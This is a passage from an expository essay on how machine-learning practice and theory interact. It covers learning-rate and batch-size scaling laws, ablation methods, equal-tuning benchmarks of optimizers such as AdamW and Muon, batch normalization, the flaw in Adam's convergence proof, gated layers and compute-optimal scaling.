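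The largest published effort of the second kind is the "Step Law" study, *Predictable Scale* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Chinese company StepFun and elsewhere. They trained 3,700 language models from scratch on a total of about 100 trillion tokens. This took nearly a million hours on Nvidia H800 processors, or about six weeks on a thousand of them, and cost over $1 million.

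For the main part of the study, they used models with between 60 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on between 2 billion and 100 billion tokens. For each combination of model size and data size, they ran a grid search over only two hyperparameters, with learning rates from about 0.0007 to 0.008 and batch sizes from about 33,000 to 4.2 million tokens. A grid is a sensible choice here, since its weakness appears only when there are many settings. They then took the best pair from each search and fitted straight lines to the logarithms, which gave two formulas:

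$$\eta = 1.79\,N^{-0.713}D^{0.307}, \qquad B = 0.58\,D^{0.571}$$

η is the best learning rate and B is the best batch size in tokens. With ten times as many parameters, the best learning rate falls to about a fifth. With ten times as much data, it roughly doubles. If both grow tenfold, a researcher who simply copied the learning rate from the small model would set it about two and a half times too high.

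As a test, Li and colleagues held back the combination of 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. The formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of about 1.1 million tokens for this case. The team trained 120 models of this size with different settings, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.09% of the lowest found. Settings from earlier published rules gave losses within 0.4% to 1% of the lowest.

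Two regularities made this possible. When Li's team plotted the loss against the learning rate and batch size, it formed a single bowl, so they could find the bottom with a modest number of runs. The bottom was also fairly flat, so settings near the best ones gave only a slightly higher loss. They found both regularities by measurement and do not claim to have explained them. In their list of limitations, they ask for a theory from which the formulas could be derived.

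### How far the rules carry over

Li and colleagues called their law universal because it also worked for networks of different shapes, three other mixtures of training data, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Later studies support the law's general form more than its particular numbers.

*Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (Romanyukov, Novikov et al., 2026) tested the formulas on much smaller models. It analysed 935 training runs on simple children's stories, mostly using models with between 255,000 and 2 million parameters. A formula of the same form fitted well, but the original one gave learning rates that were typically four times too high. This isn't very surprising, because the smallest model in the original study was about 30 times larger than the largest in the new study's main fit, and the two studies used different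 data and vocabularies. Still, somebody who trusted the word "universal" would have set the learning rate too high for these small models.

At larger sizes, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, 2026) fitted their own rule for learning rate and batch size, for a European project that builds open language models. For 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, it gives a learning rate of about 0.0006, a little over a third of the Step Law value. They tested the rule on a model with 1.7 billion parameters left out of the fit. The predicted learning rates were off by 37% on average and the batch sizes by 22%. Some of this error probably comes from the coarse test grid, where neighbouring values differed by a factor of two. When they smoothed the measurements first, the errors fell to 28% and 10%.

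Some published rules even differ on whether the best learning rate rises or falls with more data. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* that it falls, whereas in the Step Law it rises. The table shows the best learning rate under each team's formula.

| Study | Parameters in the fitted models | Batch size | Ten times the parameters | Ten times the data |
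|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 60 million to 1 billion | tuned together with the learning rate | × 0.19 | × 2.0 |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 48 million to 983 million | tuned together with the learning rate | × 0.38 | × 1.2 |
| Romanyukov and colleagues | 255,000 to 2 million | tuned together with the learning rate | × 0.31 | × 1.7 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 550 million to 3 billion | fixed at 4 million tokens | × 0.60 | × 0.45 |

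The batch size probably accounts for the disagreement. Ajroldi and colleagues found that the best learning rate rose with the amount of data when they also tuned the batch size, and fell when they kept the batch size fixed. They suggest that with a fixed batch size, more data means more steps, so each step can be smaller. If the batch grows along with the data, each step averages over more examples and can safely be larger. A researcher who took a formula from one of these papers without noticing whether the batch size had been tuned or fixed could change the learning rate in the wrong direction.

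A straight line may also be the wrong shape for the trend. In *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 22 million and 707 million parameters and found that the trend bends upwards at larger scales, so extending a straight line from small runs gives too low a learning rate. In one test, they used runs on 5 billion and 8 billion tokens to predict the best learning rate for 100 billion. The predicted rate gave a loss only 0.0066 higher than the best rate did, but closing that gap would have taken 17% more computing. A rule that comes within a fraction of a percent of the lowest loss can therefore still leave a gap that takes much more computing to close.

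Yang and colleagues reduced the penalty to 1.2% by measuring the "effective learning rate", which is how far a step turns the weights relative to their size. This is what counts because modern networks rescale the numbers passing through them, so doubling all the weights in a layer often leaves the output unchanged. The effective learning rate followed a much straighter line. The researchers still fitted that line to measurements, but they needed some understanding of the network to know what to measure.

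### What researchers search and what they inherit

In published work, the search usually covers very few settings. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) tuned models of about a billion parameters with a plain grid over the learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero). Researchers tend to search less as models grow. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, tried three learning rates in most comparisons but only one for its two largest models, with 757 million and 1.17 billion parameters, because of the cost. The smaller runs gave some reason to think this was safe, since the best learning rate had hardly changed between data mixtures. Tuning one method more than another can still distort a comparison between them.

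Most of the remaining settings come from earlier recipes. AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer, uses β₂, the setting that caused trouble for the engineer Boris in Rahimi's speech, and β₁, which controls how long past gradients influence the direction of updates. The Step Law team, Zhou's team and Romanyukov's team all set β₁ to 0.9, β₂ to 0.95 and weight decay to 0.1. Training usually begins with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from near zero. Li and colleagues used 2,000 warm-up steps, as did Ajroldi and colleagues, who cite common practice as the reason.

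A setting that many people have used successfully is unlikely to be terrible, so copying it is reasonable, but nobody may have checked whether it is still a good choice for a new model. For example, many teams by convention lowered the learning rate during training to a tenth of its peak. In the Step Law study, Li and colleagues compared this with ending every run at 0.00001. They found that the convention made high peak rates look worse than they were, because those runs also ended with too high a rate. They think this biased earlier rules towards low learning rates. The people who fitted those rules had measured carefully but had not tested the convention.

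For the largest runs, the learning rate and batch size increasingly come from formulas fitted to experimental results. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of a large mixture-of-experts language model chose both. They put their computing budget into a formula that another team had published, got a learning rate of 0.0002147 and used 0.00021. The same team's work recommended a batch of about 54 million tokens. The developers raised it to 64 million because larger batches made better use of the hardware, and later to about 75 million because they had added processors and the old size no longer divided evenly among them.

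*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes another model, fitted its own rule using proxies with about 5 billion and 10 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion to 600 billion tokens. The rule gave a learning rate of 0.00051, while a published formula for a model called Laguna gave about 0.00032 after a rough correction for a difference in how the learning rate changes during training. The paper warns that its answer depended strongly on the data used to measure the loss and the type of formula fitted.

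Theory plays a modest part in finding hyperparameters. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes earlier work as either fitting rules with little theory behind them or deriving rules that are often impractical for large runs. However, *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) derives several of the measured trends mathematically, including the rule that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size.

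Tuning is therefore more informed than "trial and error" suggests. Researchers rarely know why a value is best, but they know which few settings to search, roughly what range of values to try, and how the best values change as a model grows. They need this knowledge most for the largest models, because they get only one attempt at training them.

Much of the work is also already automated. A program can pick random settings, stop weak runs and fit a curve without supervision. People still decide which inherited settings to question, which data to measure the loss on, and how far past its last data point to trust a curve. In the studies above, those decisions changed the results.

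## What do ablations and fair comparisons reveal?

Since tuning can change a result so much, a new method may beat an old one only because its inventors tuned it more carefully. Even a method that really is better often combines several changes, and the final score doesn't show which of them helped. Researchers use ablations to find out which parts of a system matter, and they rerun comparisons on equal terms to find out which published improvements are real.

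### How an ablation works

In an ablation, a researcher removes one part of a system, or replaces it with a simpler one, and retrains the system from scratch. She compares the two versions on the same holdout set. Ideally, she also retunes the learning rate, because the best value for the full system may be wrong for the reduced one. She should also repeat each run with different random starting weights to see how much the score varies by chance. If removing the part lowers the score by clearly more than this variation, the part matters, at least in this system.

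In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), Melis, Dyer and Blunsom ran ablations on the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a 1997 design that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Their best large LSTM, with four layers, scored 58.3. Removing variational dropout, which randomly ignores some of the network's numbers during training so that it can't simply memorise the text, worsened the score by 6.2 points to 64.5. The same removal raised perplexity by only 1.6 points in a smaller LSTM with one layer, so the importance of a part depends on the rest of the system.

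This makes it hard to divide the credit for a gain. Suppose a baseline scores 70 out of 100, and a researcher adds two parts, A and B:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 70 | 71 |
| With A | 72 | 78 |

Removing A from the full system lowers the score by 7 points, and removing B lowers it by 6. These drops add up to 13 points, although the full system beats the baseline by only 8. Adding A alone to the baseline raises the score by 2 points, and adding B alone raises it by 1. The other 5 points of the gain appear only when A and B are combined.

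She could average the two measurements, giving A 4.5 points and B 3.5, which do add up to 8. Game theorists call this the Shapley value. But this is only a convention for sharing credit. Adding or removing A never changes the score by 4.5 points in any version of the system.

Parts can also substitute for each other. If A alone scored 77, B alone scored 77 and both together scored 78, removing either one would lower the score by only one point. A researcher who concluded that neither part mattered and dropped both would lose the 8 points they add together. To rule out such overlap, she would have to test every combination, and ten parts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, each of which may need its own tuning. Most ablations therefore remove one part at a time.

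### Published gains on equal terms

Many papers do not include even that. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) charged that researchers often fail to identify where their gains come from. They thought peer reviewers' taste for technical novelty might be one reason, since it encourages researchers to present a complicated model even when the improvement came from tuning or better data preparation. Papers often propose several changes at once when only one helped. Lipton and Steinhardt wrote for a debate workshop, did not claim to give a balanced picture, and listed faults in their own papers too. Their main example of misplaced credit came from Melis, Dyer and Blunsom.

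Melis and colleagues compared the LSTM with two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and a network that Zoph and Le had found by an automated search through thousands of candidates. A Bayesian optimization program tuned six or seven hyperparameters for each design, which took thousands of training runs. The table shows perplexities on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text.

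| Design | Best earlier result at a similar size | Result after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Network found by search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

All three designs improved, and the oldest, the LSTM, went from last place to first. Random variation between runs was about 0.4 points, and the team considered a gap of 1.0 reliable. The LSTM also did best on a second dataset, scoring 65.9 against 69.8 for the searched network and 75.6 for the highway network (lower is better). On a third dataset, where the models predicted single characters, the three designs scored nearly the same.

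Melis and his co-authors could not rule out that their setup favoured the LSTM. They thought it more likely that the inventors of the highway network had tuned their own design more than the LSTM they compared it with, which is hard to avoid while developing something new. Independent work by Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, supports them, as it also beat the newer designs with a well-tuned LSTM.

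Researchers found something similar in image generation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. By 2017 there were many versions with different loss functions. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) gave seven of them the same architecture and tuned each by random search on four datasets. Most versions could reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and which one scored best could depend on the amount of tuning. The team found no evidence that any version consistently beat one from the original 2014 proposal. Repeating the study would take almost seven years on a single graphics processor, which helps explain why few people proposing a new version had compared it so thoroughly.

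Other parts of the field had the same problem. In 2017 Peter Henderson and colleagues showed that in deep reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, changing only the random seed could make the same algorithm look much better or worse. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues reimplemented many published changes to the transformer in a shared codebase and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance.

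### The optimizer benchmark

Two such tests have covered optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into training steps. Schmidt and colleagues ran one in 2021. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schmidt's team found that the best optimizer depended on the problem and that unequal tuning could account for most of the claimed speedups. Wen's team ran the other test, on language models, and first published it in September 2025.

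Most developers of language models were still using AdamW, although the inventors of newer optimizers had typically claimed that theirs trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen's team suspected that AdamW had done worse in comparisons because its settings were poor. Many of the comparisons had used a recipe from GPT-3 with a peak learning rate of 0.0006. For a model with about 100 million parameters, the team found that tuning the learning rate alone could make AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer with no advantage over AdamW could therefore have seemed twice as fast just because its learning rate was better tuned.

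The benchmark covered eleven optimizers, including AdamW, and models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The team also varied the amount of data from one to eight times the Chinchilla recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter. They tuned in three phases:

- For each optimizer, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, tried every value on a list and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They went round all the hyperparameters until nothing helped. For AdamW, this meant eight hyperparameters. They repeated the whole procedure in six combinations of model size and data.
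- This showed which settings had to change with scale. For Muon, one of the newer optimizers, it was only the learning rate. In six more combinations, using models of 300 million and 520 million parameters, they tuned just these settings.
- They fitted formulas to the best values from all twelve combinations and used them to choose settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models. A full search for AdamW at that size improved the loss by no more than 0.003 over the formula's settings.

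To measure a speedup, they fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against the amount of training data. If a new optimizer reached some loss with 10 billion tokens and the curve showed that AdamW would need 13 billion for the same loss, the speedup was 1.3.

No optimizer sped up training by more than 1.4 times. The best ones sped it up by about 1.3 times for models of up to 520 million parameters, but by only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At that size, the advantage no longer showed up on other tasks. Across ten benchmarks, the AdamW model averaged 67.15 and the Muon model 66.98. Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the recommended amount of data, according to a curve fitted to 16 runs.

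Some earlier claims failed for reasons other than a badly tuned baseline. For example, the paper that introduced the Sophia optimizer tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but its software did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate unusually low. With shuffled data, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia for models under half a billion parameters. They also found that loss curves can cross late in training, when the learning rate falls, so the optimizer with the lower loss halfway through may end with the higher loss.

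Comparisons that tune every optimizer equally can still disagree. Semenov and colleagues ran a similar benchmark at about the same time and ranked two other optimizers above Muon. Wen's team attributes most of the difference to batch size, because Semenov's most thoroughly tuned experiments used much smaller batches. If so, a fair comparison shows which optimizer is better under the conditions tested, and a laboratory with different hardware may need to run its own.

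### Muon at larger scale

Muon is the optimizer for which this matters most. For each matrix of weights, it keeps a running average M of past gradients, which is also a matrix and is usually much stronger in some directions than in others. Any such matrix can be split into three factors, and Muon drops the middle one:

$$M = U\Sigma V^{\top} \;\longrightarrow\; UV^{\top}$$

The matrices U and V hold the directions, and Σ holds their strengths. If two directions have strengths of 100 and 1, both strengths become 1, so the weak direction gets as large a step as the strong one. AdamW rescales each entry of the matrix separately, without using these directions.

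Several developers have adopted Muon despite the benchmark. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models trained with it, and still puts its advantage at about twofold.

The largest published comparison favours Muon too. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) trained models with up to 72 billion parameters (8 billion active per token) on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW and kept working well with very large batches, where AdamW got worse. Large batches let a developer spread the work over more processors, so Muon can be valuable even if it saves little data.

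But Khona's team did not tune each optimizer separately. They scaled Muon's steps to match the typical size of AdamW's and reused AdamW's learning rate, the kind of shortcut Wen's team warned against in their benchmark. Some of their test scores also come from a comparison in which Muon used twice AdamW's batch size. Muon averaged 63.5 on coding tasks to AdamW's 59.0, but 80.8 on mathematics to AdamW's 84.0.

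Part of the benchmark team now thinks the shrinking speedup was related to weight decay. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) replaced weight decay with a rule that keeps the size of each weight matrix fixed. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon again gave a speedup of about 10%, while Muon with the new rule gave 20–30%. The new rule also did better than AdamW in an 8-billion-parameter run, although the researchers chose the settings for both optimizers by hand. They were testing their own invention, so an independent rerun would be useful.

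The answer also depends on what the comparison holds equal. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), a benchmark on small models, Muon won every comparison with equal amounts of data. With equal training time, AdamW won on language, because the standard Muon software spent over half the time computing its steps. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that after enough initial training, AdamW models did better than Muon models once both were trained further for a particular use. AdamW overtook Muon sooner in larger models.

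### Many small gains and a few large ones

Ablations can also help explain the field's progress as a whole. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to trace that gain to particular inventions.

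The researchers began with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced its parts with older ones. With plain gradient descent with momentum instead of AdamW, the model needed 1.67 times as much computation to reach the same loss. It needed 1.87 times as much when the numbers were normalized after each layer's main computation instead of before it, 1.44 times as much with an older method of encoding word order, and 1.17 times as much with an older activation function, the simple formula applied between layers. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%. Even with the switch from LSTMs to transformers included, the modern design was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at this scale.

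The parts interacted as A and B did in the example above. When the team reversed four of the changes one at a time, the individual losses multiplied to a factor of 3.55. When they reversed all four together, the loss was a factor of 1.33 or 2.7, depending on how they measured it. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T. Testing each old part this way would give too much credit to the new one.

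Gundlach's team then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each:

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

C is the training compute, and 1.9 is an estimate of the lowest loss any model can reach. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To halve the part of the loss above 1.9, the transformer needs 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700, times as much compute, and the LSTM 2^(1/0.067), or about 31,000, times as much. The transformer's compute advantage therefore grows about 18-fold with each halving. A transformer without the four later changes had an exponent of 0.089, so the benefit of those changes hardly depends on scale.

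The team found one other gain that depends on scale, the Chinchilla correction. OpenAI's earlier scaling laws had led developers to put too much of a growing compute budget into larger models and too little into more data. This mistake reduces efficiency more when budgets are very large.

Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the gains are a factor of 352 from the transformer, 3.7 from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 from all the small changes together, which multiply to about 3,400. Because the factors multiply, the team used logarithms to divide the credit, assigning 72% to the transformer, 16% to the Chinchilla correction and 12% to the small changes.

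The estimate extrapolates to 2023 compute budgets tens of thousands of times larger than those of the team's biggest runs. If the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000, though the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain in all these cases. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on the choice of training data, and they admit that better settings for the LSTM might exist. That is a serious possibility after what happened to the LSTM in 2017, but tuning would remove most of the gap only if it changed how the LSTM scales.

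If these results are roughly right, small experiments can overstate or understate how much a method helps in larger models. The speedup from ordinary Muon shrank as models grew, while the transformer's advantage increased. Gundlach's team points out that a method could even do worse than its rivals in small models but better in large ones, so researchers who tested it only in small models would discard it. The effect of scale also matters for automated researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that even if they produced much better algorithms, the full benefit might not come until there was enough compute to use them.

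### Real gains and false ones

The reruns don't refute step 2 of the argument from practice, but they change its account of how progress happened. People did improve AI largely without theory, and the transformer is too large a gain for tuning alone to explain easily. But they also published many improvements that disappeared when somebody tuned the older method equally well. Keeping whatever scored better would have kept those too. Developers of large models seem to have been more careful, since most of them stayed with AdamW through years of claims that another optimizer was twice as fast.

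An automated researcher that runs thousands of comparisons would need similar caution. Much of this is routine work, such as tuning the baseline as hard as the new method, repeating runs, testing at several sizes and waiting until training ends. None of these steps requires a theory, and a program could do most of them, but they multiply the number of experiments needed for each reliable result.

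Ablations show researchers which parts of a method matter, and under what conditions. Lipton and Steinhardt call ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding a method, and batch normalization shows why it isn't sufficient. Its inventors said it worked by reducing shifts in the numbers passing between layers during training. Other researchers repeated this as fact, although later work suggested it may be wrong. An ablation would not have tested this explanation, because removing batch normalization would lower the score whether or not the explanation was true.

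## Has theory led practice or followed it?

Researchers can test the explanation of a method, which an ablation can't do, by leaving the method in place and interfering with the supposed cause of its success. In 2018 a team at MIT did this with batch normalization, a technique that Rahimi had said nobody understood, and the inventors' explanation failed the test. Other popular methods came with a faulty proof or no explanation. Theory has done better at predicting how settings must change as networks grow.

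### Batch normalization

Each unit in a network produces one number for every example in a batch. Batch normalization subtracts the batch's average μ from these numbers and divides by their standard deviation σ:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma \hat{x} + b$$

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If four examples give 2, 4, 6 and 8, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so normalization turns them into −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training sets γ and b, which can undo the normalization where that lowers the loss.

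In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) started from a theory. Every training step changes all the layers at once, so the average and spread of a later layer's inputs keep changing, and the layer has to keep readjusting. They called this internal covariate shift and designed batch normalization to reduce it. With this method, an image classifier reached the same accuracy in one-fourteenth of the training steps.

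Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues at MIT reintroduced the shift in layer inputs in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They trained an image network with batch normalization and added random noise to the normalized values. The noise's average and spread changed at every step, so later layers received less stable inputs than in a network without normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the ordinary batch-normalized one, and much better than the unnormalized one. Adding the same noise to the unnormalized network stopped it from training at all.

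The average and spread may be a poor measure of what a layer has to adjust to, so the team also measured how much a layer's gradient changed when they updated the layers before it. By this measure, batch normalization often made the shift larger.

Santurkar and colleagues think that batch normalization works by smoothing the loss. On a smooth surface, the gradient changes little over a short distance, so training can take larger steps. They measured this effect and proved a version of it under certain conditions. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) raises the possibility that at least part of the benefit comes from separating the length of the weights from their direction. The noise experiment's evidence against the original explanation is stronger than either paper's evidence for a replacement.

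In this case theory did lead practice, but the theory was probably wrong, and believing it could have held people back. Santurkar's team tried other kinds of normalization that made the inputs to layers less stable than no normalization did, and networks using them trained about as well as those using batch normalization. Someone who trusted the original explanation would have had little reason to try these methods.

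### The flaw in Adam's proof

The Adam optimizer came with a mathematical guarantee. For each parameter θ, it keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of the squared gradient. Each step moves m a fraction 1 − β₁ of the way towards the new gradient, and v a fraction 1 − β₂ of the way towards its square:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

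$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon}$$

Averaging the gradient steadies the direction of the steps, and dividing by √v shortens the steps for parameters with large gradients. (Standard software also corrects both averages for starting at zero.) The 2015 paper that introduced Adam claimed to prove that Adam's average loss on convex problems approaches that of the best fixed parameters.

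*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019), first published in 2018, found the mistake in the proof, which relied on the step size, η/√v, never growing. In Adam it can grow, because a large gradient gradually fades from the average, which lowers v.

The paper's counterexample has one parameter x, which must stay between −1 and 1. The slope of the loss is 3 on every third step and −1 on the other two. The slopes add up to +1 over each cycle, so the best value is x = −1. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η gets there, because its steps of −3η, +η and +η move x by −η per cycle. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, Adam divides the slope of 3 by about 2.86 and the two slopes of −1 by about 1.31 and 1.04. Its steps are then about −1.05η, +0.76η and +0.97η, so x rises by about 0.68η per cycle and ends up at +1, the worst value allowed.

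Nobody trains with β₂ = 0.1, but Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any settings in the range people normally use, there is a problem on which Adam fails. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, extended this to all values of β₁ and β₂, and to AdamW and Muon. They point out that the earlier theorem already covered the settings used for GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3.

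Reddi's team proposed a repair called AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest v so far, so that the steps can't lengthen when v shrinks. *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (2019) then reported a flaw in AMSGrad's proof and fixed it. According to Heilman and Mohanty, Adam still seems to be more widely used than AMSGrad, and the original Adam paper has nearly 250,000 citations.

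Developers had a fair reason to keep using Adam. Each counterexample is a problem constructed to defeat Adam after its settings are fixed, whereas a developer can choose the settings after seeing the problem. Other theorists have shown that Adam can converge when the settings are chosen this way. Still, the failed proof revealed a real weakness in Adam, which can give too little weight to large, informative gradients that occur rarely. Practitioners had already seen such failures, and the analysis helps explain why a high β₂, which gives Adam a longer memory, works better.

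### Gated layers

Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, offered no explanation for one of his later improvements to it. A transformer contains feed-forward layers, which multiply their input x by a matrix, replace negative numbers with zero and multiply by a second matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced them with gated layers:

$$\max(xW_1, 0)\,W_2 \;\longrightarrow\; \big(\phi(xW) \otimes xV\big)\,W_2$$

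The symbol ⊗ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and φ is a simple function applied to each number. Where an entry of φ(xW) is close to zero, it blocks the matching entry of xV, like a closed gate.

The new layer has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer reduced its inner width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of parameters the same. The best gated layer had about 4% lower perplexity on held-out text than the ordinary layer, with a log-perplexity of 1.633 compared with 1.677. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because in shorter runs, which he repeated four times, the gap in log-perplexity was 0.055 and the standard deviation between repeats was about 0.005.

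His comparison also separated the effect of φ from the effect of the gate. Changing φ without adding a gate gave no improvement after full training, with scores of 1.679 and 1.683, while adding a gate without φ gave 1.648. Most of the gain therefore came from multiplying the two lists. Shazeer gave no explanation for the gated versions' success, writing that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

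Developers of open language models widely adopted gated layers. Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave a partial explanation. It analyses two-layer networks in the kernel regime, where networks are so wide that their weights barely move during training. Training speed then depends on a condition number, much as in Rahimi's gradient descent example. In this analysis, adding a gate lowers the condition number by a factor proportional to the number of input features.

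In experiments on larger networks, including GPT-2, Lyu and colleagues found that gates mainly speed up training and hardly affect the gap between training and test loss, which fits their analysis. But their derivation assumes the kernel regime, in which features stay nearly fixed, and the features inside a real language model change a great deal during training, so the derivation may not apply there. The explanation also came after the method, as it did for Lion, an optimizer found through program search.

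### Where theory saved trials

Theory has been most useful for keeping the numbers in a network at a sensible size. Dividing the starting weights by √n, as in the example of 10,000 inputs, keeps the signal steady if the layers only multiply and add. But most networks also replace negative numbers with zero, which removes about half of the signal's mean square at each layer. The signal's typical size therefore shrinks by a factor of √2 per layer, or about 33,000 over 30 layers. Multiplying the starting weights by √2 cancels this. Kaiming He and colleagues derived the correction in 2015, so a developer who knows it doesn't need to search for the right scale.

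A similar analysis preceded the residual connection, one of Aschenbrenner's examples of a simple hack. Training passes gradients backwards through the layers, and each layer multiplies them by some factor. If the factor is 0.5, only about a millionth of the gradient is left after 20 layers. Adding a layer's input to its output adds 1 to the factor, which gives the gradient a direct path back. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023), a collection of interviews, Kyunghyun Cho says that many techniques came from efforts to understand why training was difficult. He adds that researchers identified vanishing gradients in the early 1990s and studied them through that decade. If he is right, the residual connection was a simple fix for a problem that researchers had spent years working out.

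Theory saves the most computing in choosing the learning rate. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, is a set of rules for how the learning rate and starting weights should change with a network's width.

With random starting weights, a unit's sum over n inputs grows only like √n, because many of the products cancel. A training step changes the weights in directions that match the inputs, so the changes reinforce each other and their effect on the sum grows like n. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, η, however wide the layer is, so η has to shrink like 1/n to keep the effect of a step the same. If a learning rate of 0.002 is best for the inner layers at a width of 256, the rule gives 0.000125 at a width of 4,096.

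μP also shrinks the network's final output more strongly than the usual starting weights do. Simon and colleagues explain that all workable scalings lead to one of two kinds of behaviour as the width grows. Either the internal features freeze and only the output changes, or the features keep learning. μP is designed to keep them learning.

With these rules, a developer can tune a narrow network and reuse its settings in a wide one. To test this, Greg Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters in 2022 and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took about 7% as much compute as training the large model. The large model beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size.

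The theory shows how the learning rate should change but doesn't give the rate itself, so somebody still has to tune the small model. It describes infinitely wide networks, and Simon's team admit that it doesn't fully explain why the transfer works so well at ordinary widths. For depth, theorists have two candidate rules that lead to different behaviour, and don't yet know which matters more.

Theory has also suggested new optimizers. Simon's team count Shampoo, SOAP and Muon as theoretically motivated. All three use the directions in a layer's gradient matrix. Although theory motivated Muon, nobody derived its speedup before measuring it, and the measurements still conflict. Simon's team list as an open problem why Adam and Muon beat plain gradient descent on language models.

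### Scaling laws

With a scaling law, researchers can predict the loss of a model that nobody has trained, but they can't derive the law from a description of the network and its data. A common form is

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and E is the lowest loss that any amount of either could reach. Researchers fit all the other numbers to small runs. The exponents are small. If α is 0.34, ten times as many parameters reduce the second term by a little more than half.

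A developer can use the formula to divide a compute budget C, which is about 6ND. A larger model leaves less computation for data. At the best split, a 1% increase in N lowers the loss by as much as a 1% increase in D, which gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

If α and β are equal, the model and the data should both grow in proportion to √C, so each should be about 3.2 times larger when compute increases tenfold. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found roughly this in the Chinchilla project of 2022. Two years earlier, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended a model about 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data for the same tenfold increase. If compute increases a thousandfold, Kaplan's rule gives a model about 170 times larger trained on 6 times as much data, while equal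 scaling increases both about 32 times.

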